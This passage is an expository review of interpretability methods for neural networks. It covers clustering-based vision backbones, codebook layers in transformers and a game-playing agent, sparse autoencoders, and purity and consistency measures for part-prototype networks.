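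Training alternates between clustering the images within each class and adjusting the backbone so that images lie closer to the sub-centroids of their own class than to those of other classes. Because the backbone keeps changing, each step also updates the sub-centroids, combining 99.9% of a sub-centroid's old value with 0.1% of the mean of the images newly assigned to it.

The clustering step also pushes the clusters within each class towards equal size, which prevents all the images from ending up in one cluster. As a result, the cluster centres need not correspond to natural kinds of picture. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used four sub-centroids per class. If a tenth of the goose photographs show geese in flight, four equal clusters would each hold a quarter of the photographs, so none could contain only flying geese.

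Wang and colleagues also trained a variant with sub-centroids that a person can look at. They trained a ResNet-50 normally for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), then tied each sub-centroid to the training image with the most similar representation. For the last ten epochs, each sub-centroid was the current representation of its image. This resembles projection in ProtoPNet, but it uses whole images, and the backbone keeps learning afterwards. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.49% to 76.37%, compared with 76.20% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

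With these 4,000 centres, Deep Nearest Centroids reached 76.64% accuracy, about the same as the 76.57% reached by a network that kept all 1.2 million training images and classified each new image by its nearest neighbours. Both networks had the same amount of training. A person still could not look through 4,000 images for every decision, but that is about 300 times fewer than the full training set.

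Wang and colleagues write out the network's decisions as rules. For example, the network classifies an image as a goose if it is more similar to one of the four goose images than to any of the 3,996 images for the other classes. The rule is exact because it restates how the network classifies images, but it does not explain why the backbone represents two images as similar.

### How FEC builds its clusters

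*Neural Clustering based Visual Representation Learning* introduced FEC in 2024, a backbone that computes new cluster centres for each image. FEC first divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 56 by 56 grid of blocks and represents each block as a vector. It then alternates between encoding layers, which use clusters to pass information between blocks, and pooling layers, which use clusters to replace the grid with a smaller one.

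Both begin the same way. Two learned projections (multiplications by a matrix of weights) turn each block's vector into a key, used to measure similarity, and a value, containing the information to pass on. The network lays a coarser grid over the image and averages the keys and values within each cell to get one starting centre per cell. It then assigns each block to the centre, anywhere in the image, whose key has the highest cosine similarity to the block's own.

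To aggregate a cluster, the network averages the values of its blocks together with the centre's starting value:

$$R_o = \frac{C_o + \sum_{n\in o} V_n}{1+N_o},$$

where $C_o$ is the starting value of centre $o$, $V_n$ is the value of block $n$, and $N_o$ is the number of blocks assigned to the centre. Suppose that there are four blocks, that blocks 1 and 2 form the first grid cell, and that blocks 3 and 4 form the second. To keep the arithmetic short, each value is a single number.

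| Block | Key | Similarity to centre 1 | Similarity to centre 2 | Assigned to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 | centre 1 | 8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | centre 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | centre 2 | 3 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | centre 2 | 1 |

Centre 1 starts with the key (0.5, 0.5) and the value 5, the averages of blocks 1 and 2. Centre 2 starts with the key (0, 1) and the value 2. After assignment, centre 1 has only block 1, so its new value is (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5. Centre 2 has the other three blocks, so its new value is (2 + 2 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2.

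Centre 1 ends at 6.5, although its only member has a value of 8, because its starting average included block 2. Block 2 therefore contributes a quarter of the weight in centre 1, even though a map of the clusters would show it in a different colour. The effect is weaker in larger clusters. In FEC's first pooling layer, 3,136 blocks share 784 centres, so the average cluster has four blocks and the starting average makes up a fifth of the result.

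An encoding layer then sends each centre's value back to the blocks in its cluster. For each block, it multiplies the value by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the block's similarity to the centre, passes the result through a small learned network, and adds the output to the block's vector. If the layer applies the sigmoid function to the unchanged similarity, block 1's factor is 0.67 and the small network receives 0.67 × 6.5, or about 4.4. Pooling layers instead pass on the centres themselves as the next, smaller grid.

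The grid shrinks from 56 by 56 to 28 by 28, then 14 by 14, then 7 by 7. A person can trace each of the 49 final centres back to a region of the photograph by following the assignments through the pooling layers. These regions need not be rectangular and can follow the outline of a bird. The classifier averages the 49 centres and applies a single layer to the result.

### Later and earlier clustering backbones

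FEC built on Context Cluster, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. *CLUENet* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Context Cluster as the first network to use clustering systematically as a general way of processing images. Like FEC, Context Cluster assigns each point to one centre, but it clusters only within local windows and uses the clusters to exchange information. FEC extended clustering to the pooling layers, so one layer's clusters become the next layer's building blocks.

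*CLUSTERFORMER* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2023), from the same year as Context Cluster, uses soft assignment. It makes a small change to cross-attention, a standard operation in which one set of vectors collects information from another. Suppose patch a scores 2 with centre 1 and 1 with centre 2, while patch b scores 0 with both. Ordinary cross-attention applies a softmax over the patches, so centre 1 takes 88% of its content from a and 12% from b. ClusterFormer applies the softmax over the centres instead, so patch a belongs 73% to centre 1 and 27% to centre 2, and patch b belongs half to each.

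ClusterFormer repeats this step three times, updating the centres each time. It then sends every patch a mixture of all the centres, weighted by similarity. Liang and colleagues call the centres "prototypes" because each represents the features in its cluster. But the network computes them afresh for every image, so a user cannot look up the same prototype for two different photographs, as they can with ProtoPNet.

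CLUENet, published in December 2025, mixes soft and hard assignment. Each centre collects information from all the pixels in the feature map, weighted by similarity, but each pixel then receives information from only its most similar centre. The network computes these hard assignments once per stage and reuses them in the stage's later blocks, which saves computation and leaves fewer maps to inspect. However, the maps show only which centre each pixel received information from, and the pixels that contributed to that centre may be anywhere in the image.

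*Hyperbolic Hierarchical Clustering for Visual Representation Learning* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) presented HCFormer, which groups patches within local windows and, in parallel, groups whole windows across the image. It compares patches by cosine similarity and windows by their distance in hyperbolic space. In this curved space, the room grows very fast with distance from the origin, as the number of branches in a tree does with distance from the root. Wei and colleagues chose it to represent hierarchies, such as parts within objects.

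HCFormer's assignments are soft and depend on position as well as features. The share of patch $i$ that goes to centre $j$ is a softmax over $\alpha D(x_i,c_j)+b_{i,j}$, where $D$ is the similarity, $\alpha$ is a learned scale, and $b_{i,j}$ is a learned bias for the relative position of the patch and the centre. If a patch has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to two centres and $\alpha$ is 1, then without a bias it belongs 55% to the first and 45% to the second. A positional bias of 0.5 towards the second changes the shares to 43% and 57%, so the patch belongs mostly to the centre it resembles less.

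Clustering backbones seem to lose little accuracy. On ImageNet, FEC's largest version reached 81.2%, against 81.3% for Swin-Tiny, an attention-based network of about the same size. HCFormer's largest version reached 82.4% with about a sixth more parameters than Swin-Tiny. ClusterFormer's larger version reached 83.41%, slightly above the 83.02% of the comparable Swin network. But the ranking of the clustering backbones depends on the data. When Song and colleagues trained them on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ClusterFormer scored 73.99%, while FEC scored 79.33% and CLUENet 82.44% at a similar size.

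### The evidence that these networks are interpretable

Accuracy does not tell us whether a person can understand the clusters. The table shows what the designers offer as evidence for that.

| Network | Centres | Designers' description | Evidence about interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TELL (2022) | persistent | "inherent interpretability" | two visual analyses of how training progresses |
| Deep Nearest Centroids (2022) | persistent | "transparent classifier" | sub-centroid images for four classes, a written rule, two explained predictions |
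| ClusterFormer (2023) | per image | "transparent pipeline" | one figure with assignment maps |
| FEC (2024) | per image | "fully transparent" | one figure with assignment maps |
| CLUENet (2025) | per image | "transparent deep architecture" | assignment maps, some beside maps from other networks |
| HCFormer (2026) | per image | "interpretable by design" | one figure with assignment maps |

*Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023), a review of the field, reports that the two visual analyses of TELL showed performance improving and representations becoming more distinct during training, which is evidence that the network learns to separate groups. Wang and colleagues measured how much accuracy they lost by using real training images as centres, but they used examples to support the claim that people can understand those images.

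The main texts of the papers on FEC, ClusterFormer, CLUENet and HCFormer report no tests with people, and no tests of whether removing a single cluster from an image changes the prediction. In their ablation experiments, designers leave out or alter a component, retrain the whole network and measure its accuracy. These experiments show whether the component helps a network learn, but little about how a finished network uses a particular cluster.

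Some of the papers also report scores for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. To get these scores, the designers added further layers to the backbone and trained with labelled pixels, so the scores measure how useful the features are, not how good the clusters are. A direct test would compare the backbone's own clusters with outlines drawn by people, with plain rectangles and clusters from an ordinary network's features as baselines.

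The assignment maps were also clustered again after the network had run. The paper on FEC says that 49 clusters are too many to comprehend, so its designers merged them by running k-means on the final centres, then smoothed the resulting maps. CLUENet's and HCFormer's designers merged clusters in the same way. HCFormer's figure shows two to five clusters per photograph, although the network ends with 16. A map with three neat regions may therefore look neat partly because of processing that had no part in the prediction.

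CLUENet's comparison with other networks is the closest to a test. Song and colleagues compared its maps with those of Context Cluster, ClusterFormer and FEC, and with heat maps from a convolutional network and an attention-based one. They judged the clusters of Context Cluster and ClusterFormer to be fragmented, and said that FEC and CLUENet separated objects clearly from the background. This at least shows that clustering does not guarantee tidy regions. But Song and colleagues designed CLUENet themselves and based their judgement on a few images. CLUENet's examples in the main text are also all correctly classified, so they don't show whether its maps look different when the network is wrong, which users would need to know.

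Wei and colleagues also conclude from their results that HCFormer is more interpretable than conventional convolutional and attention-based networks. Their maps show only HCFormer, so they cannot establish this, though HCFormer may well be easier to understand.

### Do visible assignments make a network transparent?

The designers mainly argue that a person can see which features the network grouped at each stage and so follow how it gets from pixels to a prediction. The FEC paper contrasts this with methods such as Grad-CAM, which work backwards from a finished prediction to mark the regions that mattered.

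FEC's map shows which blocks were grouped together, but a person has to guess which property produced the grouping. FEC compares keys, which a learned projection computes from each block's vector. If the vectors recorded how bright and how green each block is, a projection that keeps brightness would group a white bird with a white cloud, and one that keeps greenness would group a green bird with the leaves around it. Real vectors have dozens or hundreds of entries, and few of them correspond to a property with a name.

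The projection that controls the groups may not have learned to do so. Song and colleagues found a flaw in FEC's pooling layers, whose assignments produce its maps. The key projection only decides which centre each block joins. Because this choice is all-or-nothing, small changes to the projection's weights usually don't affect it, so training has no signal for improving them. When Song and colleagues used FEC's pooling in their own network, accuracy was 78.07% with the projection and 78.09% when they removed it and compared the blocks' vectors directly. They attribute the problem to small datasets, although their explanation does not depend on the amount of data. The groups are not arbitrary, because the vectors are still trained, but nothing trains the pooling layer to group them better.

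Following the assignments also misses some of the information that reaches a cluster. Suppose an encoding layer puts a bird's head and a nearby branch in the same cluster, so that the head's vector now contains information about the branch. If the next pooling layer separates the two, the map shows a region for the head without the branch, although the branch has already affected the head's vector. For tasks such as object detection, FEC also adds a shortcut that passes on information from the original grid, regardless of the clusters. Finding out what a region depends on would require changing the pixels outside it and checking whether its centre changes.

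Attention has the same problems. In self-attention, each image patch collects information from the other patches, with weights that depend on the similarity of learned projections. The FEC paper calls its method an "exclusive variant" of self-attention and matches the two step by step. Peng and colleagues had already described k-meansNet's soft assignments as a form of attention. If attention weights are doubtful explanations because we can't tell from them what determined the output, assignment maps start with the same weakness.

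Song and colleagues raise this doubt about rival models, citing a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace. They write that noise in the input or chance in training may affect attention weights, making them questionable as explanations. Yet their own model, CLUENet, forms its centres with what they call cosine attention. The obvious check is to train the same clustering backbone several times from different random starting weights and compare the maps, but none of the four papers on clustering backbones reports this in its main text.

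In reply, the designers can point out that an assignment map records a step the network actually carried out, not an approximation fitted afterwards, and that each cluster corresponds to a definite region of the image. The paper on FEC contrasts this with networks that collect information in learned vectors tied to no particular region. Liang and colleagues add that ClusterFormer follows expectation-maximisation, a well-known clustering procedure that alternates between assigning points and updating centres.

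FEC's maps record a step the network performed, so they are not invented, but the same is true of attention maps. FEC has a stronger defence because it uses hard assignment, so when the network dispatches information, each block receives it only from the centre of its own cluster. In ordinary attention, many small weights can add up to a large effect. For that one dispatch step, FEC's map fully shows which centre each block received information from.

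Three of the other clustering backbones lack some of this advantage. HCFormer and ClusterFormer let every patch draw on several centres, so a map with one colour per patch doesn't show how the patch's membership is split among them. In CLUENet, removing the soft aggregation lowered accuracy from 78.75% to 76.97%, and Wei and colleagues credit soft clustering with part of HCFormer's improvement in segmentation. Designers who want more accuracy therefore have a reason to use soft assignments, even though hard ones are easier to read.

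It might still be possible to recover the reasons behind an assignment. The method in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* traces assignments back to input variables without changing or retraining the clustering model. A version for FEC could perhaps show whether FEC grouped two blocks by colour or by texture. But that would be a post-hoc explanation, which the designers of these backbones set out to make unnecessary.

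## Codebooks of hidden states, and what they add to clustering afterwards

A codebook layer compares the activations at a chosen point inside a network with a list of learned vectors, called codes, and passes on the best match instead of the activations. The codes serve as cluster centres that stay the same for every input, so a person can collect the inputs that trigger a particular code and try to work out what it stands for.

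### Replacing an activation with its nearest code

Engineers call this operation vector quantisation and also use it to compress data. Given codes $c_1,\dots,c_K$, it replaces an activation vector $h$ with

$$q(h)=c_{j^*},\qquad j^*=\arg\min_j\|h-c_j\|^2.$$

A codebook layer assigns each activation to its nearest code, as in the assignment step of k-means, and then replaces the activation with that code. With codes at 2 and 10, activations of 1 and 5 both become 2, so later layers receive the same value for both.

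The substitution gets in the way of training, as the all-or-nothing assignments in FEC's pooling layers do. Moving the activation from 5 to 5.1 still gives 2, so the gradient (how much the loss changes when a number changes slightly) is zero and the earlier layers learn nothing. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, write as

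$$\hat h = h + \text{sg}[\,q(h)-h\,].$$

The function sg, or stop-gradient, leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant when the gradient is calculated. In the example, $\hat h$ is 5 + (2 - 5) = 2, so the later layers receive the code. The gradient, however, is calculated as if the layer had passed $h$ on unchanged. If a higher output would lower the loss, training raises $h$, even though the output stays at 2 until $h$ passes 6.

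Training also has to move the codes. Chang and colleagues use one loss term to pull each selected code towards the activations it replaces, and another, the commitment loss, to pull the activations towards their codes. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the commitment loss but updates each code with a running average of the activations assigned to it, as Deep Nearest Centroids does with its sub-centroids. A code with no assigned activations never moves, so the method restarts such dead codes at activations that the codebook represents badly. The commitment loss tightens the groups artificially, as a clustering loss does.

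### How Codebook Features combines several codes

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) lets the network use several codes at a time. Its layer computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code, picks the $k$ most similar codes, and replaces the activation with their sum. For example, an activation of (3, 4) has similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.14 to the codes (2, 0), (0, 3) and (-1, 1). With $k$ = 1 the output is (0, 3), and with $k$ = 2 it is (2, 3). An activation of (6, 8) gives the same outputs, because cosine similarity does not depend on the activation's length.

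They applied this to transformers, the design behind most language models. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running vector for the token. A codebook replaces the output of one head or block just before it is added. If only the heads have codebooks, the feedforward blocks can still add any vector, so the codes describe only part of the computation.

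Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to trained networks and fine-tuned them, using the original loss plus a term that keeps the codes close to the activations. The codebook layer passes on very little information. Choosing one code from 10,000 conveys 14 bits and choosing eight conveys 91, compared with 16,384 bits for an ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers.

### Superposition and the choice of k

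One reason to use codebooks is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons respond to several unrelated features. For example, two neurons can represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (-0.5, 0.87) and (-0.5, -0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's value changes with all three features, so it doesn't stand for any single one. A codebook with these three vectors as its codes can tell the features apart, because an activation for one feature has a similarity of 1 to its own code and -0.5 to the other two.

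With $k$ = 1 this works only if the features occur one at a time. If the first two are present together, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), which is equally similar to both codes, so the layer has to drop one of them. With $k$ = 2 the layer picks both codes, and their sum reproduces the activation exactly.

A layer with $k$ = 1 therefore behaves like clustering, because it puts every activation in exactly one group. To record both the month that a sentence mentions and whether its tone is positive, neutral or negative, it needs 12 × 3 = 36 codes, one for each combination. A layer with $k$ = 2 needs only 12 codes for months and 3 for tones. But a code's meaning may then depend on the codes active alongside it. Tamkin and colleagues imagine a network in which codes 1 and 2 together represent happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together represent cars. They think this is unlikely to happen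 to a large extent, because the layer chooses codes by simple similarity.

### A test in which the right answer is known

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes match real features by training a small transformer on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 numbered states. The machine moves at random from each state to one of ten permitted next states. The network receives only digits, so the states 18, 00 and 39 appear as 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and it has to learn which moves are permitted.

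Each feedforward layer has 128 neurons. With $k$ = 1 and codebooks throughout, some codes in the last three of these layers came to represent particular states, and others a state together with the digit after it (686 such combinations are possible). Code 2543 in one layer, for example, responds to the 0 in state 40. When a state code was active, the network was at that state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best neuron for each state, with its threshold set to catch the same share of that state's occurrences, the figure was 70.5%.

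Tamkin and colleagues then took 500 random transitions and replaced the active state codes in the feedforward layers with those of another state. The network's predictions shifted almost entirely to what would follow the other state. Swapping the codes in a single feedforward layer, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. This experiment is better evidence than a list of inputs that activate a code, because it shows that the network uses the codes in the way their labels suggest.

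However, the network with these clear codes was bad at its task. The table shows the share of its generated moves that the machine allows.

| Where the codebooks are | Active codes (k) | Codes per codebook | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | | | 96.77% |
| Attention heads only | 1 | 2,000 | 96.39% |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 63.65% |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 76.32% |
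| Heads and feedforward blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 91.53% |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 95.82% |

The state codes come from the model that scored 63.65%. With codebooks throughout the network, only $k$ = 128 restored performance to nearly the original level. At that setting each codebook sums 128 codes, as many as the layer has neurons, so explaining one step would mean reading 128 codes in every codebook. The network with codebooks only on its attention heads kept almost all its accuracy, but its feedforward blocks, where the state codes had been found, were unconstrained.

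Some codes in the later layers also responded to several states. Tamkin and colleagues found that states sharing a code tended to have similar continuations, and they suggest that by that point the network is shifting from recognising the state to predicting what follows. Such a code has a function, but a person who did not know the machine's rules would probably see an arbitrary list of numbers.

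### Codes in language models

Codebooks made a language model moderately worse at predicting real text. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, with codebooks on the attention heads and $k$ = 8. Its loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters (2.72). Raising $k$ to 64 reduced the loss to 2.55. Even with a fast search for the most similar codes, the model generated text at about half the original speed.

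Some codes were for months after a preposition, names starting with B, and years in the 2000s. Codes were not always active on the obvious word. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information at one token and retrieves it from another.

To test whether such codes affect the output, Tamkin and colleagues forced codes for a topic to be active while the model generated text. The share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when a topic code replaced one of the eight active codes in each affected codebook, and to 95% when copies of a topic code replaced all eight. The codes clearly influence the topic, but the measure was loose, because a text counted as football if it contained any word from a list that included "player", "goal" and "league". Filling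 all eight places with the same code is also an extreme intervention, so the 95% result shows little about how much that code matters in ordinary use.

A more serious limit is that the comparison with neurons may favour the codes, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. They first collected codes that seemed to have simple meanings, then wrote text patterns to match those meanings, and finally searched the whole network for the neuron that best fitted each pattern. The codes' precision was over 30% higher on average than the neurons'. This shows that some codes match a simple pattern more precisely than any neuron does, but not what a typical code is like. In the state-machine network, Tamkin and colleagues also found codes with no discernible pattern.

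Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, object that the evidence for codebooks is mainly qualitative. This objection is fair for the catalogue of codes but less fair for the swapping and steering experiments, which measure effects.

### Codes in a game-playing agent

Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) got a much less favourable result in a less selective study, *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. They examined IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how its environment will change and represents each image of the game Crafter by a combination of codes from a codebook of 512. They recorded 714 episodes of play and used Grad-CAM to mark the part of the image that mattered for each code. About 90% of the heat maps were empty. The remaining 205,231 maps covered 477 of the codes.

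Eaton and colleagues then cut out the marked regions and passed them through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If a code stands for one kind of thing, its crops should have similar representations. For most codes, the crops were barely more alike than randomly chosen crops. A few codes had more similar crops, including those for stone, grass, water and the numbers in the agent's inventory, but some of these also had crops that did not fit. The main examples were picked by how often a code occurred, not by how it looked, so they are more representative than the codes in the neuron comparison.

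Their measure has its own weaknesses. Grad-CAM may produce an empty heat map even when a code has influence. The ResNet-50 learned from photographs, so it may represent all small pieces of game graphics similarly, which would raise the score of the random crops and hide real differences. The method also looks for objects, so it could miss a code for brightness or for an edge at a certain position. Eaton and colleagues did not swap codes to see what changed, and they studied only one agent in one game.

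Still, the crops that Eaton and colleagues show support the scores, and the result has a plausible explanation. IRIS learns to rebuild the whole image from all its codes together, and each vector it quantises draws on the entire image, so no object needs its own code. In the state-machine test, the network needed to track one discrete state at a time, which a single code can represent well. The two results are compatible if codes become readable when the task divides into separate, recurring conditions. One good counterexample is enough to support Eaton and colleagues' conclusion that quantisation alone does not make a network interpretable, but results from one game don't establish how often codes are unreadable in other networks.

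### Post-hoc codebooks against k-means

A codebook can be separate from the network. Yu and colleagues fitted one to the last-layer activations of finished language models without changing the models, placing a small encoder before the codebook and a decoder after it. After training the codebook, they represent each concept by the mean of the encoded activations assigned to its code. The result is again a set of cluster centres, but in a space slightly reshaped by the encoder.

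They compared this with k-means and with hierarchical clustering, which builds clusters by repeatedly merging the closest ones. To test whether a concept matters, they removed its direction from the representation that the model uses to decide, and measured the change in the model's confidence. Removing the direction (0, 1) from (3, 4), for example, leaves (3, 0). The codebook had the largest effect in six of nine comparisons. With RoBERTa, an older text classifier, the methods produced similar changes, such as 0.493 for the codebook and 0.499 for k-means on film reviews. With LLaMA, a text-generating model, the codebook produced a larger change, 0.123 against 0.050 on toxic comments.

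Yu and colleagues also asked three language models to rank the concepts by how well they fitted the classifier's output. The codebook ranked best in eight of twelve settings, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. The models were given both the text and the prediction, so the rankings measured whether a concept looked relevant, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. For 500,000 tokens, the codebook took about nine minutes and used 2.5 GB of memory, while k-means took seven minutes and used 17.5 GB.

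A year earlier, the same group had tried a more elaborate design. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a codebook to predict the activations of a higher layer from those of a lower one. The codebook can give the same word different codes depending on how it is used. For example, "entertainment" got one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one. But the decoder also receives the unquantised activations, so the codes do not carry all the information used in the prediction.

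According to the abstract, this design outperforms clustering and sparse autoencoders. On the test of removing a concept, it came first in 5 of 12 settings, hierarchical clustering in 3, a simpler codebook in 2 and two sparse autoencoders in 1 each. The most extreme result was on film reviews with RoBERTa, where the accuracy of a small classifier reading the edited representations fell to 5.9%. Guessing between the two possible labels would give about 50%. The edit therefore nearly always led the classifier to the wrong label, so the test measures more than the loss of information.

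Garg and colleagues also asked 14 annotators to look at word clouds for 19 film reviews, without seeing the reviews, and guess whether the model had judged each one positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's judgments 78.2% of the time with word clouds from the codebook and 54.1% with those from hierarchical clustering. This is encouraging, but 19 reviews is a small sample, and the study included neither k-means nor a sparse autoencoder.

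Both codebooks depend on choices familiar from k-means. Garg and colleagues start their codes from k-means centres. When they started from random activations instead, the language-model judges rated the resulting concepts lower. They also found that larger codebooks leave more codes unused. With 50 codes, the network spread its assignments as widely as if it used about 30 codes equally, and with 1,200 codes, about 185. As in k-means, the number of codes does not measure how many concepts the data contain.

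### Codes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, like a codebook with $k$ above 1, builds each activation from a few learned vectors, but it gives each vector a strength. A common version computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ highest values and sets the others to zero. The values that remain multiply the learned vectors, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. With the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can write (3, 4) as three times the first plus four times the second. A codebook with the same two vectors returns (1, 1), and would return (1, 1) for (4, 3) as well.

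The two methods differ by degree. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a 2025 paper on reasoning in language models, clusters sentences using sparse autoencoders with only 5 to 50 learned vectors, far fewer than usual. With so few vectors, each has to cover a broad kind of reasoning step.

Tamkin and colleagues argue for discarding activation strengths. A feature may be easy to name from its strong activations while its weak activations carry unrelated information, which people will miss if they look only at the strongest examples. A code is either present or absent, so it has no weak activations that could carry unrelated information.

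Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, forced all feature strengths in sparse autoencoders and similar networks to be 0 or 1. They scored each feature's interpretability by having a language model describe it from examples, then having a language model use the description to judge whether the feature was active on new text. The on-off features scored higher on average than continuous ones but reproduced the activations less accurately. When they weighted each feature by how often it was active, the continuous features did slightly better. Some of the on-off features were active very often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret.

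The weighted score matters more to a person trying to follow a prediction, because they will see the frequent features repeatedly. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once held in weak activations had moved into these frequent features. Built-in codebooks could have the same problem. In one of Tamkin and colleagues' models, a few codes were active extremely often and most were hardly ever active, so a list of clear but rare codes may cover little of what the network does.

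A direct comparison by Yu and colleagues favours codebooks. On film reviews, removing a code changed a Qwen model's confidence by 0.296, compared with 0.058 for removing a sparse autoencoder feature. But they kept only the strongest feature for each token, although sparse autoencoders are built to combine several. The sparse autoencoder was also ready-made, while the codebook was trained on the task's texts. Yu and colleagues present the comparison as complementary.

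Neither method has a clear advantage in stability. Garg and colleagues point to earlier findings that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts can learn different features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes to fix this by requiring each learned vector to be a weighted average of real activations or, for large datasets, of k-means centres computed from them. It reports better stability with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the stability claim, because two training runs that begin with the same vectors can end with similar ones without having converged on anything in the data. A codebook that starts from the same k-means centres in every run would need to be checked for the same problem.

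### What building the codes in adds

The best evidence that a built-in codebook differs from a post-hoc one is a control experiment by Tamkin and colleagues. In the state-machine network with codebooks on the attention heads, they froze the original weights and trained only the codes. Valid transitions fell from 96.39% to 58.48%, and to 43.44% when they trained the codes only to reproduce the activations. On Wikipedia text, next-word accuracy fell from 46.16% to 31.22% and 28.35% respectively. They did not tune each version fully, but the gaps are large, so a network that works well through a codebook has adapted its weights to it.

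This makes the codes a more complete account of the network they describe, but that network is a fine-tuned copy of the original. Someone who has to examine a model already in use cannot learn about it from the copy's codes and needs a post-hoc method, whose explanation will not fully match the model. In 2020, Liu and Arık, in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, measured this mismatch by predicting an image classifier's output from cluster membership alone. If an image belongs 80% to a cluster in which 90% of the training images are horses, and 20% to one in which 10% are, the prediction is 74% horse. On CIFAR-10, with 15 clusters at each of four layers, this method matched the classifier's answer for 92.3% of test images. On CIFAR-100, with 20 broader classes, it matched only 61%.

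Clusters that miss 39% of a model's answers can still help a person find similar cases. Liu and Arık asked 18 people to pick the training image most like a given test image. Over 316 trials, participants chose images found through the clusters 130 times and the nearest neighbours from the network's last layer 56 times. The clusters drew on several layers, including early ones that mostly reflect colour and shape, so the advantage may come more from the choice of layers than from clustering.

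A fair test would compare built-in codes with post-hoc methods at equal model performance. For Tamkin and colleagues' larger language model, the natural comparison is with k-means or a sparse autoencoder fitted to the ordinary 160-million-parameter model, with codes and clusters sampled at random and scored in the same way. Their main experiments compare codes only with neurons, while Yu's and Garg's studies compare post-hoc methods with one another.

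Other researchers are trying to keep the benefits of a built-in constraint with fewer drawbacks. Ferrao and colleagues limit how many units can be active during training and remove the limit afterwards, so the finished network runs like any other transformer. In tests on small models, they found more specialised neurons without a significant loss of performance, although overall activity became less sparse. *TopK Language Models* (2025) keeps the constraint permanently, so the network's own hidden states take the form of sparse autoencoder features. The paper reports interpretability comparable to that of sparse autoencoders fitted after training. If that holds, the advantage of building the features in is the absence of reconstruction error rather than easier interpretation.

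## Whether each centre stands for one recognisable thing

Eaton and colleagues examined codes in a game-playing agent and found that, for most of them, the image regions linked to the same code had little in common. Part-prototypes are easier to test because the CUB bird dataset labels 15 body parts, such as the beak, throat and tail, each marked as a point on the photograph. A program can find where a prototype matches best in each photograph and check whether the match is consistently on the same part.

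### Purity, consistency and stability

Purity, a measure from the paper on PIP-Net, looks at the ten image patches that activate a prototype most. It is the share of them that contain the prototype's most frequent body part:

$$\text{purity}=\max_k \frac{n_k}{10},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of patches that contain part $k$. Suppose a prototype has these ten patches.

| Patches | Labelled parts they contain |
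|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | throat and beak |
| 5 to 7 | throat |
| 8 and 9 | crown |
| 10 | none |

The throat appears in seven patches, the beak in four and the crown in two, so the purity is 0.7. A network's purity is the average purity of its prototypes.

A high purity score does not show which property of the part the prototype responds to. If all ten patches contain a throat, the score is 1 whether the prototype responds to red feathers, stripes or the shadow under the beak. A high score may not even identify the part. About half of CUB's labelled points lie on or near the head, so one patch often contains several. If all ten patches contain both a throat and a beak, the score is again 1, and we can't tell which of the two the prototype responds to.

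Low purity scores can also be misleading. A prototype that responds to open water stands for one recognisable thing, but its purity could be zero because water is not a labelled part.

Huang, Xue and colleagues proposed the other two measures in 2022, in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. Their consistency score uses test photographs in general rather than the ten best matches. For each prototype, it measures how often the best-matching region of a photograph covers each labelled part. A prototype counts as consistent if that region covers the same part often enough, say in 80% of the photographs, and the network's score is the share of prototypes that pass.

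The stability score is the share of cases in which a prototype's best match still covers the same parts after random noise, too faint for a person to notice, is added to the photograph. A prototype can be stable without being consistent, for example if it matches throats in some photographs and tails in others, but noise doesn't change which part it matches in each.

Both scores depend on rough labels. CUB gives only a point for each part, so evaluators have to guess the part's extent by drawing a box of fixed size, as Turbé and colleagues point out. A box that fits a wing is much too large for an eye.

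### How ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net compare

Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, list purity scores for several designs on CUB.

| Design | Backbone | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 0.35 |
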